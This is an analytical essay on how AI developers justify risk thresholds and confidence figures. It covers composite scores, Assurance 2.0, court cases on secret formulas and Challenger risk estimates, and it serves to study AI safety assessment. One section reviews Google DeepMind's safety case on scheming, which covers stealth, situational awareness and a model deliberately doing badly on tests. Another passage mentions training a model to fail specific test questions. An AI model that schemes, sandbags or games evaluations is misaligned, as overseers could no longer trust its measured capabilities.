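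AI developers accumulate this kind of record slowly. A bank gets 250 results a year from roughly the same model, while a developer may release only a handful of models, each different from the last. Suppose a developer makes ten forecasts and claims 90% confidence in each. If each forecast actually has only a 70% chance of being right, the developer still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight right.

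A rule-out threshold also implies a prediction. The chatbot developer claims that no model scoring under 60% can help a novice, so a researcher could give novices a model that scores 55% and compare them with a control group. If the assisted group did better, that would count against the threshold, whatever the specialists' unpublished reasoning. But each comparison requires a full uplift trial, so running 250 of them is impractical.

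Regulators could also copy the common-portfolio exercise by sending several developers the same invented test results and asking each one which safeguards it would require and how much risk it thinks would remain. No developer would have to reveal its formula. If one developer consistently gave much lower estimates than the others, the regulator would know to examine that developer's calculation first.

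A regulator could set an equivalent of the output floor where a public test exists. For example, it could require certain safeguards for any model that completes the 32-step simulated network attack, even if the developer concludes from its own risk model that they are unnecessary. Biology has no comparable standard that experts accept, so a floor there would be harder to defend.

### Catastrophes

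A claim about the annual chance of a catastrophe can't be checked against results soon enough to be useful. If one developer puts that chance at one in a million and another puts it at one in a thousand, both will almost certainly see a year without a catastrophe. Some philosophers argue that a proven record can justify relying on a calculation nobody can explain, but no such record exists for events this rare.

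Developers can measure each step that would lead to a catastrophe and combine the results. Suppose an attacker has to get past three safeguards, and each one stops all 300 independent test attacks against it. That supports a failure rate of about 1 in 100 for each safeguard. Multiplying the three rates gives a combined rate of one in a million, apparently supported by only 900 tests.

Butler and Finelli's objection applies here because the safeguards may fail together. If one in ten of the attacks that beat the first safeguard also beats the other two, the combined failure rate is one in a thousand, a thousand times the rate obtained by multiplying the three separate rates. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this. If 3,000 varied attacks were sent through all three at once, there would be about a 95% chance at that rate that at least one would get through. But if none did,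 the result would support only a failure rate below one in a thousand.

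## Composite risk scores and figures for overall confidence

A composite risk score often combines different kinds of quantities, such as how bad a harm would be and how likely someone is to notice it in time. The developer then compares the score with a limit, so a reader without the formula has to judge two unexplained numbers. The failure rates of several safeguards are at least the same kind of quantity, although multiplying them can mislead.

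### A score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a threshold argument with an invented example. A company estimates from tests and field data that its AI system for analysing processes has a risk score of 0.18. This is below the company's approved limit of 0.25, so the company accepts the system for deployment.

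Nobody could tell from this whether the system is safe, partly because the score has no unit. If 0.18 is the chance of a fatal accident in any year, the company shouldn't deploy the system. If it is the share of the system's outputs that need a minor correction, the limit may be stricter than necessary.

A composite risk score may also depend on how its parts are weighted. Suppose the score is a weighted average of three risk ratings: 0.1 for privacy, 0.1 for errors and 0.5 for security. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the score is 0.18. If security counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, it is 0.30. If the maximum acceptable score lies between those figures, the system passes with the first set of weights and fails with the second.

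The score also has a margin of error, which depends on the number of tests. If the company ran 100 tests and the system failed 18 of them, the score is 0.18 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.27, which includes the limit. If the system failed 72 of 400 tests, the score is still 0.18, but the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.22, so the system is clearly under the limit.

Finally, someone at the company approved the threshold of 0.25. A reader would want to know what they expected to go wrong just above it that would not go wrong just below it, and whether they had already seen the score of 0.18 when they approved it.

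The example is only a sketch, and Lee and colleagues ask for much more elsewhere in the paper. They want developers to declare the formula in advance, carry the uncertainty through the calculation, check whether the measurements are correlated and justify the choice of thresholds.

The paper's own case study shows how easily a limit can become ambiguous. In a pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the model. The paper presents its 5% limit as the largest acceptable difference between the two pairings, but then compares the limit with the 2.8% itself. The pairing with the model could have reached 8% and still passed if the limit applies to the difference, but only 5% if it applies to that pairing's own inconsistency.

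### Priority numbers and risk matrices

Engineers often rate each way a product could fail on severity, occurrence and detection, using a scale of 1 to 10 for each. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. A high detection rating means people are unlikely to notice the problem in time.

Here are two invented hazards for an AI model:

| Hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
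|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps an attacker shut down a hospital network | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Gives customers wrong advice about refunds | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

The formula ranks them as equal, although almost anyone would deal with the hospital first. Ties like this are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products. For example, 24 combinations give 60.

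The deeper problem is that the ratings are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily 3.3 times as bad. On many scales, each point stands for a multiple, such as ten times as many deaths or incidents. If every point on all three scales meant a factor of ten, the right formula would add the ratings. The hospital hazard would then score 15 and the refund hazard 12, making the hospital hazard a thousand times worse.

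A fixed limit on the product can also exempt a catastrophic hazard from action. Suppose a developer has to act on any hazard whose product is above 50. If it improves its monitoring enough to lower the hospital hazard's detection rating from 3 to 2, the product falls to 40 and the developer no longer has to act, even though the severity is still 10. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the product in their joint handbook with a table that gives priority to severity.

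Instead of multiplying likelihood by severity, a risk matrix plots them against each other in a grid, where each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. The risk analyst Tony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, because so many different risks share a rating.

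A risk matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a two-by-two grid scores likelihood and harm from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and harm 0.10 is rated medium because its likelihood is in the upper half. A hazard with likelihood 0.40 and harm 0.35 is rated low because both scores are in the lower half. But the expected harm is 0.065 for the first hazard and 0.14 for the second, so the hazard rated low has more than twice the expected harm.

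Cox showed that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. AI misuse probably follows that pattern, since spam is common and attempts at biological weapons are rare.

Formulas that combine probability and severity work poorly for extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite, even if a model had only a negligible chance of causing one. A severity scale that stops at 10 gives human extinction the same rating as a much smaller disaster. If the scale had no maximum, extinction would outweigh every other hazard, even if it were very unlikely. For such cases, British safety regulation instead requires whoever is responsible for the risk to keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

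Scores still have uses. A team with 300 possible hazards can use rough scores to choose quickly which ones to examine first, provided that any hazard with a very high severity gets a full review whatever its score. A score can also show whether a hazard is getting better or worse, as long as nobody changes the formula. If two reviewers rate the same hazard separately, they can begin their discussion with the ratings on which they differ.

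Some comparisons between hazards don't depend on the formula. If one hazard rates at least as high as another on severity, occurrence and detection, it will rank at least as high under any formula that rises with each rating. An assessor who has the ratings but not the weights can identify those pairs of hazards and treat the order of the rest as unsettled.

### Twenty claims at 95%

A developer or reviewer may also want a single figure for confidence in a whole safety case. A simple way to get one is to estimate how likely each supporting claim is to be true and then combine the estimates.

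Suppose the conclusion requires 20 claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each one. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If nobody knows how the claims depend on each other, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It would be 95% if the claims were either all true or all false, and 0% if no two could be false together, because the 20 separate 5% chances of a false claim would then add up to 100%.

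A safety argument of this kind fails if any one of its claims is false. For a given level of confidence in each claim, the argument is therefore more likely to hold if the claims tend to be false together. This differs from safeguards, which protect less well when they tend to fail together.

If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims all being true, the assessor has to be about 99.7% sure of each one to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If nobody knows how the claims depend on each other, being 99.75% sure of each is enough to guarantee 95% confidence in the conclusion. Few people could justify that much confidence in a claim such as "this test covers the skills an attacker would need".

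In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that they used to recommend both calculations, multiplying the probabilities or, more cautiously, adding the doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use. Both methods always produced very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument, and took almost no account of how the argument worked.

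Some claims give a second way to support the same conclusion, so they do not add another thing that could go wrong. For example, a developer might look for a fault both by testing a program and by analysing its code. If each method has a 90% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 99% if the methods are independent, and at least 90% even if they are not. A formula that multiplied the two figures would give 81%, so the developer would get a lower score for doing a second check.

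### NASA's review of confidence formulas

Researchers have proposed many formulas that are more elaborate. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian belief networks, which link claims by conditional probabilities. Six used methods that record ignorance separately from disbelief, and one used a weighted average.

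The inventors of these twelve techniques had usually applied their formula to one sample argument and shown that the result looked reasonable. Only two of the techniques had been assessed empirically. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the worked examples for ten, then looked for a case where each of the twelve formulas gave an implausible answer. Where they could, they varied the inventors' own examples to avoid the objection that they had chosen unsuitable settings. They found implausible answers for nine of the twelve. They had not reproduced a worked example for two of the other three, so the lack of a counterexample for those two is little reassurance.

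Averaging can produce a misleading confidence figure. One of the techniques calculates confidence that a computation is correct as the weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof that the software meets it. If the specification is wrong and the proof is perfect, the average is somewhere in the middle, even though the proof doesn't make the computation any more correct.

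A counterexample shows only that a formula can't be trusted in every case. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that the formula might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but they argue that its inventors would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this. Until such evidence exists, they don't think anyone should recommend these formulas as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

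They suggest starting with extreme cases when assessing a new formula. An assessor could do this even with a developer's private formula, by choosing the inputs and asking the developer to run them. If removing the most important piece of evidence barely changes the score, the assessor may have reason to question the formula, even without seeing its weights.

### Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, the method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, reviewers estimate their confidence as a probability only in the last step. They first check that the conclusion follows from the claims and that the evidence supports those claims. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. The developer must answer each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn.

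To judge a piece of evidence, they can use a confirmation measure, which shows how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One such measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)],

where the top line is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and the bottom line is its probability if the claim is false. A result of zero means that the evidence doesn't discriminate at all.

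In the chatbot example, the claim is that the model can't help a novice make a weapon, and the evidence is a score below 60%. Suppose a harmless model would score below 60% in 95% of cases. If a dangerous model would do so in only 5% of cases, the ratio is 19 and its natural logarithm is 2.9, so the low score is strong evidence. But if the test is so hard that a dangerous model would also score below 60% in 90% of cases, the ratio is 1.06 and the logarithm is 0.05. The harder test adds almost nothing, yet someone who was already 90% sure that the model was harmless would still be about 90% sure afterwards, which sounds reassuring.

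For reviewers who do combine probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the calculation based on why there are several claims, such as to cover different circumstances or to check the same thing in different ways. They report that this method avoids the NASA counterexamples. This is their assessment of their own method, and avoiding known counterexamples is a less demanding test than the experiments Graydon and Holloway wanted.

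Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of both words and numbers contributing to disasters. Decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously concerned about how the seals would behave in the cold.

According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation on software that supports Assurance 2.0, the doubt that the software calculates for an argument is "not used for overall decisions". It helps assessors keep track of the argument's strong and weak parts, which the software marks with colours on a diagram. Assessors can also use the calculated figures to decide where a less critical system needs less evidence.

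Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an AI safety case in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025). They applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not provide dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to produce, although trying to produce them could improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they had language models act as a panel of experts and revise their answers over several rounds. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong. In SaferAI's cyber models, estimates from simulated experts implied less total risk than estimates from human experts.

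### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Barrett later led an outside review of Google DeepMind's published safety case on whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the case's argument in two steps. First, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Second, Google DeepMind's tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

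Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. Each read it alone first, to avoid groupthink. They then checked the logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' natural bias towards their own conclusion.

The evidence was rated in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". The stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the kind of stealth that would matter in real use. The situational awareness results were also rated moderate for the tasks and weak for real use.

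Barrett and colleagues considered reporting likelihood ratios but decided against it. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine each test from different angles, but did not find the outputs directly useful.

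Of the 11 tests of situational awareness, nine checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers thought the 11 tests amounted to about three independent ones. If each result were 1.5 times as likely from a model without situational awareness as from a model with it, 11 independent results would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 86, but three would give only 3.4. Anyone who had entered all 11 into a formula as independent results would have been far too confident that the model lacked awareness.

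The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind had chosen the pass rate for the awareness tests arbitrarily, so it might be too low.

The safety case's whole conclusion depends on the term "severe harm", which the safety case does not define. In a separate paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more precise definition, so they defined the term themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

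The definition of severe harm affects one of the reviewers' main criticisms. Google DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth as well. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which ordinary mistakes got past the controls. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, and a bad software release in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's losses were less than half that amount. Under Google DeepMind's looser description, it is debatable whether even the CrowdStrike failure counts.

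Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. In the safety case, it had also acknowledged several of the problems, including that it had few human scores for comparison, that its tests might be too hard or too specific, and that a model might deliberately do badly on them. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future.

The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the document, but it may have been mainly a research paper, which would make some of the criticisms less serious. The reviewers praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of Assurance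 2.0.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A board member may see only the final score, or a statement that confidence is high. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose checking whether the person making a decision understands the argument behind it. That person would write a short statement claiming to understand the decision, the system and the safety argument well enough, and would list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

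The evidence would come from testing whether decision-makers can explain the argument, reason with it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. For the system that scored 0.18, an assessor might ask a director to predict how the score would change if the weight on security doubled. Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They designed tests for the company's decision-maker but have not yet tried them on anyone.

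## When an unexplained calculation should be trusted

A board member who can't follow a developer's risk calculation may still be right to rely on it, just as most people rely on bridges and prescribed drugs they don't understand. But someone has checked the bridge engineer's calculations, and the drug has been through trials. An unexplained AI threshold may have been neither checked nor tested, so a reader needs to know what else could justify relying on it.

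### Relying on someone who has the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes in relativity, although he doubts he could ever learn the mathematics. He argues that a person has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think somebody else has good reason to believe it. A layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs, so it is often more rational to defer.

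This describes most of the people who rely on a safety case. In the chatbot example, the board trusts the head of safety, who trusts the testing team, who trust the panel that chose the 60% threshold. Hardwig adds that such a chain must end with someone who has the evidence. The case for the threshold gets no stronger as each person passes it on. If the panel chose 60% because it was a round number, everyone above the panel is relying on a threshold that has no evidence behind it, even if they are all honest.

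The best reply is that Hardwig's argument applies only where there are experts, by which he means people who have carried out a long and systematic inquiry of a kind that can settle the question. Structural engineers have done that for bridges, but it is less clear that anyone has studied in that way how much uplift makes a chatbot too dangerous to release. When specialists reviewed Righetti's model of bioterrorism, some gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

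### Methods that work before anyone can explain them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed that the drugs worked, which mattered more to patients than the explanation. A plausible explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise.

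Some writers conclude that hospitals should choose the most accurate AI system even if nobody can explain its answers, and that preferring an understandable one may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that patients benefit only if doctors use the system well, which is easier when they understand it.

An accurate method can be unsafe when someone uses it to answer a different question. A well-known model of pneumonia deaths predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a doctor who used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Anthropic ran a similar risk when it took uplift ratios meant for real-world attempts and applied them to scores for written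 plans.

Philosophers have also defended computer simulations whose steps are too numerous for anyone to check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that researchers can justifiably believe a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks its results against measurements.
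- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see whether they give the same result.
- The method's history of successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Durán and Formanek also require researchers to show that these sources are themselves reliable. For example, nobody should trust a simulation that depends on random numbers if its random number generator produces a pattern. They admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

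A risk model for bioterrorism does poorly by these standards because the events it predicts are too rare for anyone to validate it or for the method to have a track record. Someone with the formula can check the arithmetic and compare the answer with that of a differently built model, but the developer must still rely mainly on expert judgement.

Developers can fairly argue that they still have to decide whether to release a model, and that ignoring the calculation would not give them a better one. They can also test parts of it, such as how often a safeguard fails. These points justify using the calculation as one input to the decision, but not treating its final figure as confirmed.

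### Too complicated or merely secret

The medical and simulation arguments are also limited when applied to AI thresholds. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that people use "black box" both for formulas too complicated for anyone to understand and for formulas their owners keep secret. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, but the people who calculated a threshold such as 2.8× could explain their assumptions and method if they chose to.

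A developer that keeps a threshold secret needs a reason for the secrecy. It can't defend its silence by pointing out that medicine often uses treatments it can't fully explain. Doctors who prescribe lithium don't fully know how it works, so they aren't hiding the mechanism from patients, whereas the developer has an explanation and is withholding it.

### Attackers and people who train to the test

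The most serious reason to withhold an explanation is security, because fully explaining a biological threshold could help someone make a weapon. Some thresholds are sensitive even without an explanation. If a developer announced that its monitoring system alerts staff after five suspicious requests in an hour, an attacker would know to send no more than four an hour.

These are good reasons to withhold some details from the public, but they rarely justify withholding everything, or withholding those details from a reviewer with a security clearance. The developer in the chatbot example could publish the number of specialists on its panel, the range of pass marks they suggested and how it combined them, without mentioning any laboratory step. Cryptographers have followed a similar principle since the 19th century, designing ciphers that remain secure when an enemy knows everything about them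 except the key.

The other argument for secrecy is that people will game a published measure. Rudin doubts this in general. If a credit score measures creditworthiness well, people can improve their scores only by becoming more creditworthy, so a score they can improve in other ways was badly designed.

Her reply is less convincing for AI safety tests, which nearly always measure a substitute for what matters. A developer could train a model to fail 33 particular biology questions without making it less useful to a weapon maker. Test questions should therefore usually stay secret from the people who train the model.

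But the risk of gaming doesn't justify secrecy when a developer sets its own threshold. The company already knows the number, so hiding it from the public doesn't stop the company from tuning its model to pass. Secrecy protects against gaming only when someone else, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator, sets the threshold and keeps it from the developer.

### Ordinary mistakes

Secrecy can also make simple errors harder to challenge. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of the entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant who can't see how the tool uses each answer has trouble showing that an error affected the score.

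A complex model may be no more accurate than a simple one. Rudin describes a model with three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an understandable model performs equally well. A weaker version of her proposal would require companies to report how well an understandable model performs.

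Rudin also thinks the incentives are wrong, because a mistaken score can add years to a person's prison sentence without harming the company that sold it. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter that rated the air "good" when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never find out what went wrong.

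Publishing a formula doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its mistakes. Outsiders can find faults in a secret formula by comparing its predictions with results, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis score. But that takes time and enough cases, while someone with access to the spreadsheet can find a wrong cell in minutes.

### Four court rulings

Courts have had to decide how much access people need to a calculation that affects them. Four cases are useful because in each one a person or company with something to lose challenged the calculation, and the judges had to explain their decisions.

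**Eisai v NICE (England, 2008).** NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, recommended the drug donepezil for moderate but not mild Alzheimer's disease. It relied on an economic model in a spreadsheet. NICE gave Eisai, which sold the drug, a read-only copy, so the company couldn't change an assumption and run the model again. Eisai argued that this made the consultation unfair.

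The High Court sided with NICE on this point, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It held that fairness required a fully working copy of the model, because without one Eisai was at a significant disadvantage in challenging its reliability. The judges did not find that the model was wrong, and NICE did not recommend donepezil for mild cases until 2011, after a new review.

The difference between reading a model and running it matters for AI reviews too. A reviewer who reads that a threshold assumes a 0.1% baseline risk learns what the developer believed, but has to change that figure to, say, 0.01% and rerun the model to learn whether the threshold depends on it. An auditor in Illinois may only be allowed to read under supervision, without taking notes, which is closer to what NICE offered than to what the court required.

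*K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho, 2016) concerned a formula the state used to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many people's budgets fell, and when they asked why, state officials said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and the state had to hand the formula over.

Experts then found serious problems with how the state had built the formula. Officials had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records, many of them incomplete or implausible, and fitted the formula to the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget tool produced arbitrary results and violated the participants' right to due process. Under a later settlement, the state agreed to develop a new system.

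The state's formula was not especially complicated, and experts could find its errors from the formula and the data behind it, without waiting years for failures to accumulate. Of the four cases, Idaho's shows most clearly what secrecy can hide. It can't show how often secret formulas contain such errors, because people are more likely to sue over a formula that already seems to be producing bad results.

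**Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (Texas, 2017).** Houston's school district rated teachers partly with a formula that estimated how much each one had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS, which owned the formula, kept its code secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them with the information available.

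The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He noted that the scores could be wrong for reasons as simple as a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code. Correcting one teacher's score could also change everyone else's, which made the district reluctant to correct errors.

He rejected a separate claim that using the scores was irrational. A formula can therefore be a reasonable tool and still be unfair to use in secret. He also did not think SAS should have to publish its code. If a public body can't make a decision fairly with a secret formula, it should stop using the formula for that decision. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

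A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering several factors, including a COMPAS score that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the decision.

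The court did limit how judges can use COMPAS. They can't use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that include a score must carry warnings, for example that the method is secret and that no study had yet checked its accuracy on Wisconsin's population.

General warnings like these that a formula is secret don't help a judge decide how careful to be. A specific fact about the formula would be more useful. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who assumed it did might give that seriousness too little weight, but could adjust for the omission if they knew about it.

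None of these rulings gives the public a right to see an AI developer's calculations. The claims were against public bodies that had made decisions about particular people or products, whereas a private company's decision to release a model affects millions of people, none of whom gets a hearing. The rulings are still relevant to an assessor because the judges examined how much of the calculation someone could check and how far the decision depended on it. Loomis lost partly because his score was not supposed to settle the outcome, while in Idaho the formula set the budget.

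### One in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and NASA's managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

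Feynman looked for the reasoning and found a NASA document arguing that because people were on board, the probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. He couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. By contrast, a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of earlier uncrewed rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful engineering might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

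Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 successful missions. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% if the risk of failure is 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. The record therefore fitted both figures and gave little reason to prefer the lower one.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the programme ended in 2011. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, and roughly one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

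Feynman also recalls in his memoirs asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would prevent a flight from being completed. The engineers wrote about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it and judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he gave 1 in 100,000.

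His first answer sounded modest, but he had a very low risk in mind, and refusing to give a number only made his confidence harder to question. A developer that describes its release decision as an overall judgement may also be hiding a belief that the risk is very low, perhaps without realising it.

### Choosing between the engineers and the managers

A journalist who heard both shuttle figures in 1985 could not have repeated either calculation. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses how a novice can judge between experts who disagree, and identifies five kinds of evidence the novice might use. They apply to an unexplained threshold as follows.

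| Evidence | What an outsider can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether the developer answers specific criticisms, such as that no score could reach its threshold | A confident speaker can have a weak case |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether other specialists reached a similar value separately | They may all have started from the same draft |
| Appraisals by people who can judge experts | Who chose the reviewers, and whether they have worked in the relevant field | A leading AI researcher may know little virology |
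| Interests and biases | Who gains if the threshold is high, and who pays the reviewer | Almost everyone with the right knowledge may have a stake |
| Track record | Whether earlier dated predictions came true | Success at easy predictions may not carry over to hard ones |

Goldman warns against simply counting experts. If one person would believe whatever another says, the first person's agreement adds no evidence. If five employees endorse a threshold after the head of safety has presented it, their endorsements may add little to the head of safety's own.

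In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", Alvin Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust them. People who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see on the day whether the astronomer was right. AI developers could build a similar record with dated forecasts. It would not prove that their estimates of catastrophe are correct, but a company whose staff were regularly overconfident about next month's test results would deserve less trust on everything else.

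The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends five similar questions to policymakers. It calls the skill involved "social expertise", because people use everyday judgements to decide whom to believe when they can't judge the claim itself.

Some philosophers object that using these tests well takes expertise, because an outsider may not know whether a developer's answer to a critic was sound, or which qualifications matter. The objection is strongest for the tests based on arguments and appraisals. A reader can find out who paid a reviewer, or whether a forecast came with a date, without knowing any biology.

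### The dispute over AI frameworks

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse AI developers of much the same mistake as NASA's managers. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, published between December 2023 and March 2025, at least four of which have since been replaced. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but it presents its authors' own views.

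The first objection is to Google DeepMind's wording. The company described what it would do with models "reaching" a critical capability level, but it could only know which models it had assessed as reaching one. A test can miss an ability because the testers didn't draw it out or because the model hid it. The frameworks had procedures for false alarms, but none included an estimate of how often a test would miss a dangerous model.

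Collman and colleagues also criticise developers for covering only the dangers they can already describe. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that an estimate showing the risk to be small would be a good reason to leave it out, but that a poor understanding of the risk is not.

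They want developers to estimate the total risk, how well their safeguards work, how often their tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and how much remaining risk they would accept. Developers should explain how they arrived at each number. Here is how that might look for the chatbot, with invented figures:

- There is a 10% chance that the new model could help a novice make a weapon. The test misses 20% of such models, which contributes 2 percentage points of risk.
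- When the test does catch a dangerous model, the safeguards fail 10% of the time. This adds 0.8 points (10% × 80% × 10%).
- The developer adds 1 point for dangers that nobody has thought of.

The total is 3.8%. More than half of it comes from the test's misses, so improving the test would help more than improving the safeguards. Cutting the miss rate to 5% would reduce the total to about 2.5%, while halving the safeguards' failure rate would reduce it only to 3.4%. A reader who thinks 1 percentage point is far too low for unknown dangers could substitute a higher figure.

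Developers' documents suggest instead that nobody can yet turn these judgements into meaningful numbers. OpenAI makes its final decision by "holistic judgment", xAI describes its own decision in similar terms, and Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain. The best argument for this view is that a figure like 3.8% makes a series of guesses look like a measurement. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case decided against numerical ratings partly because the probabilities would have been so subjective.

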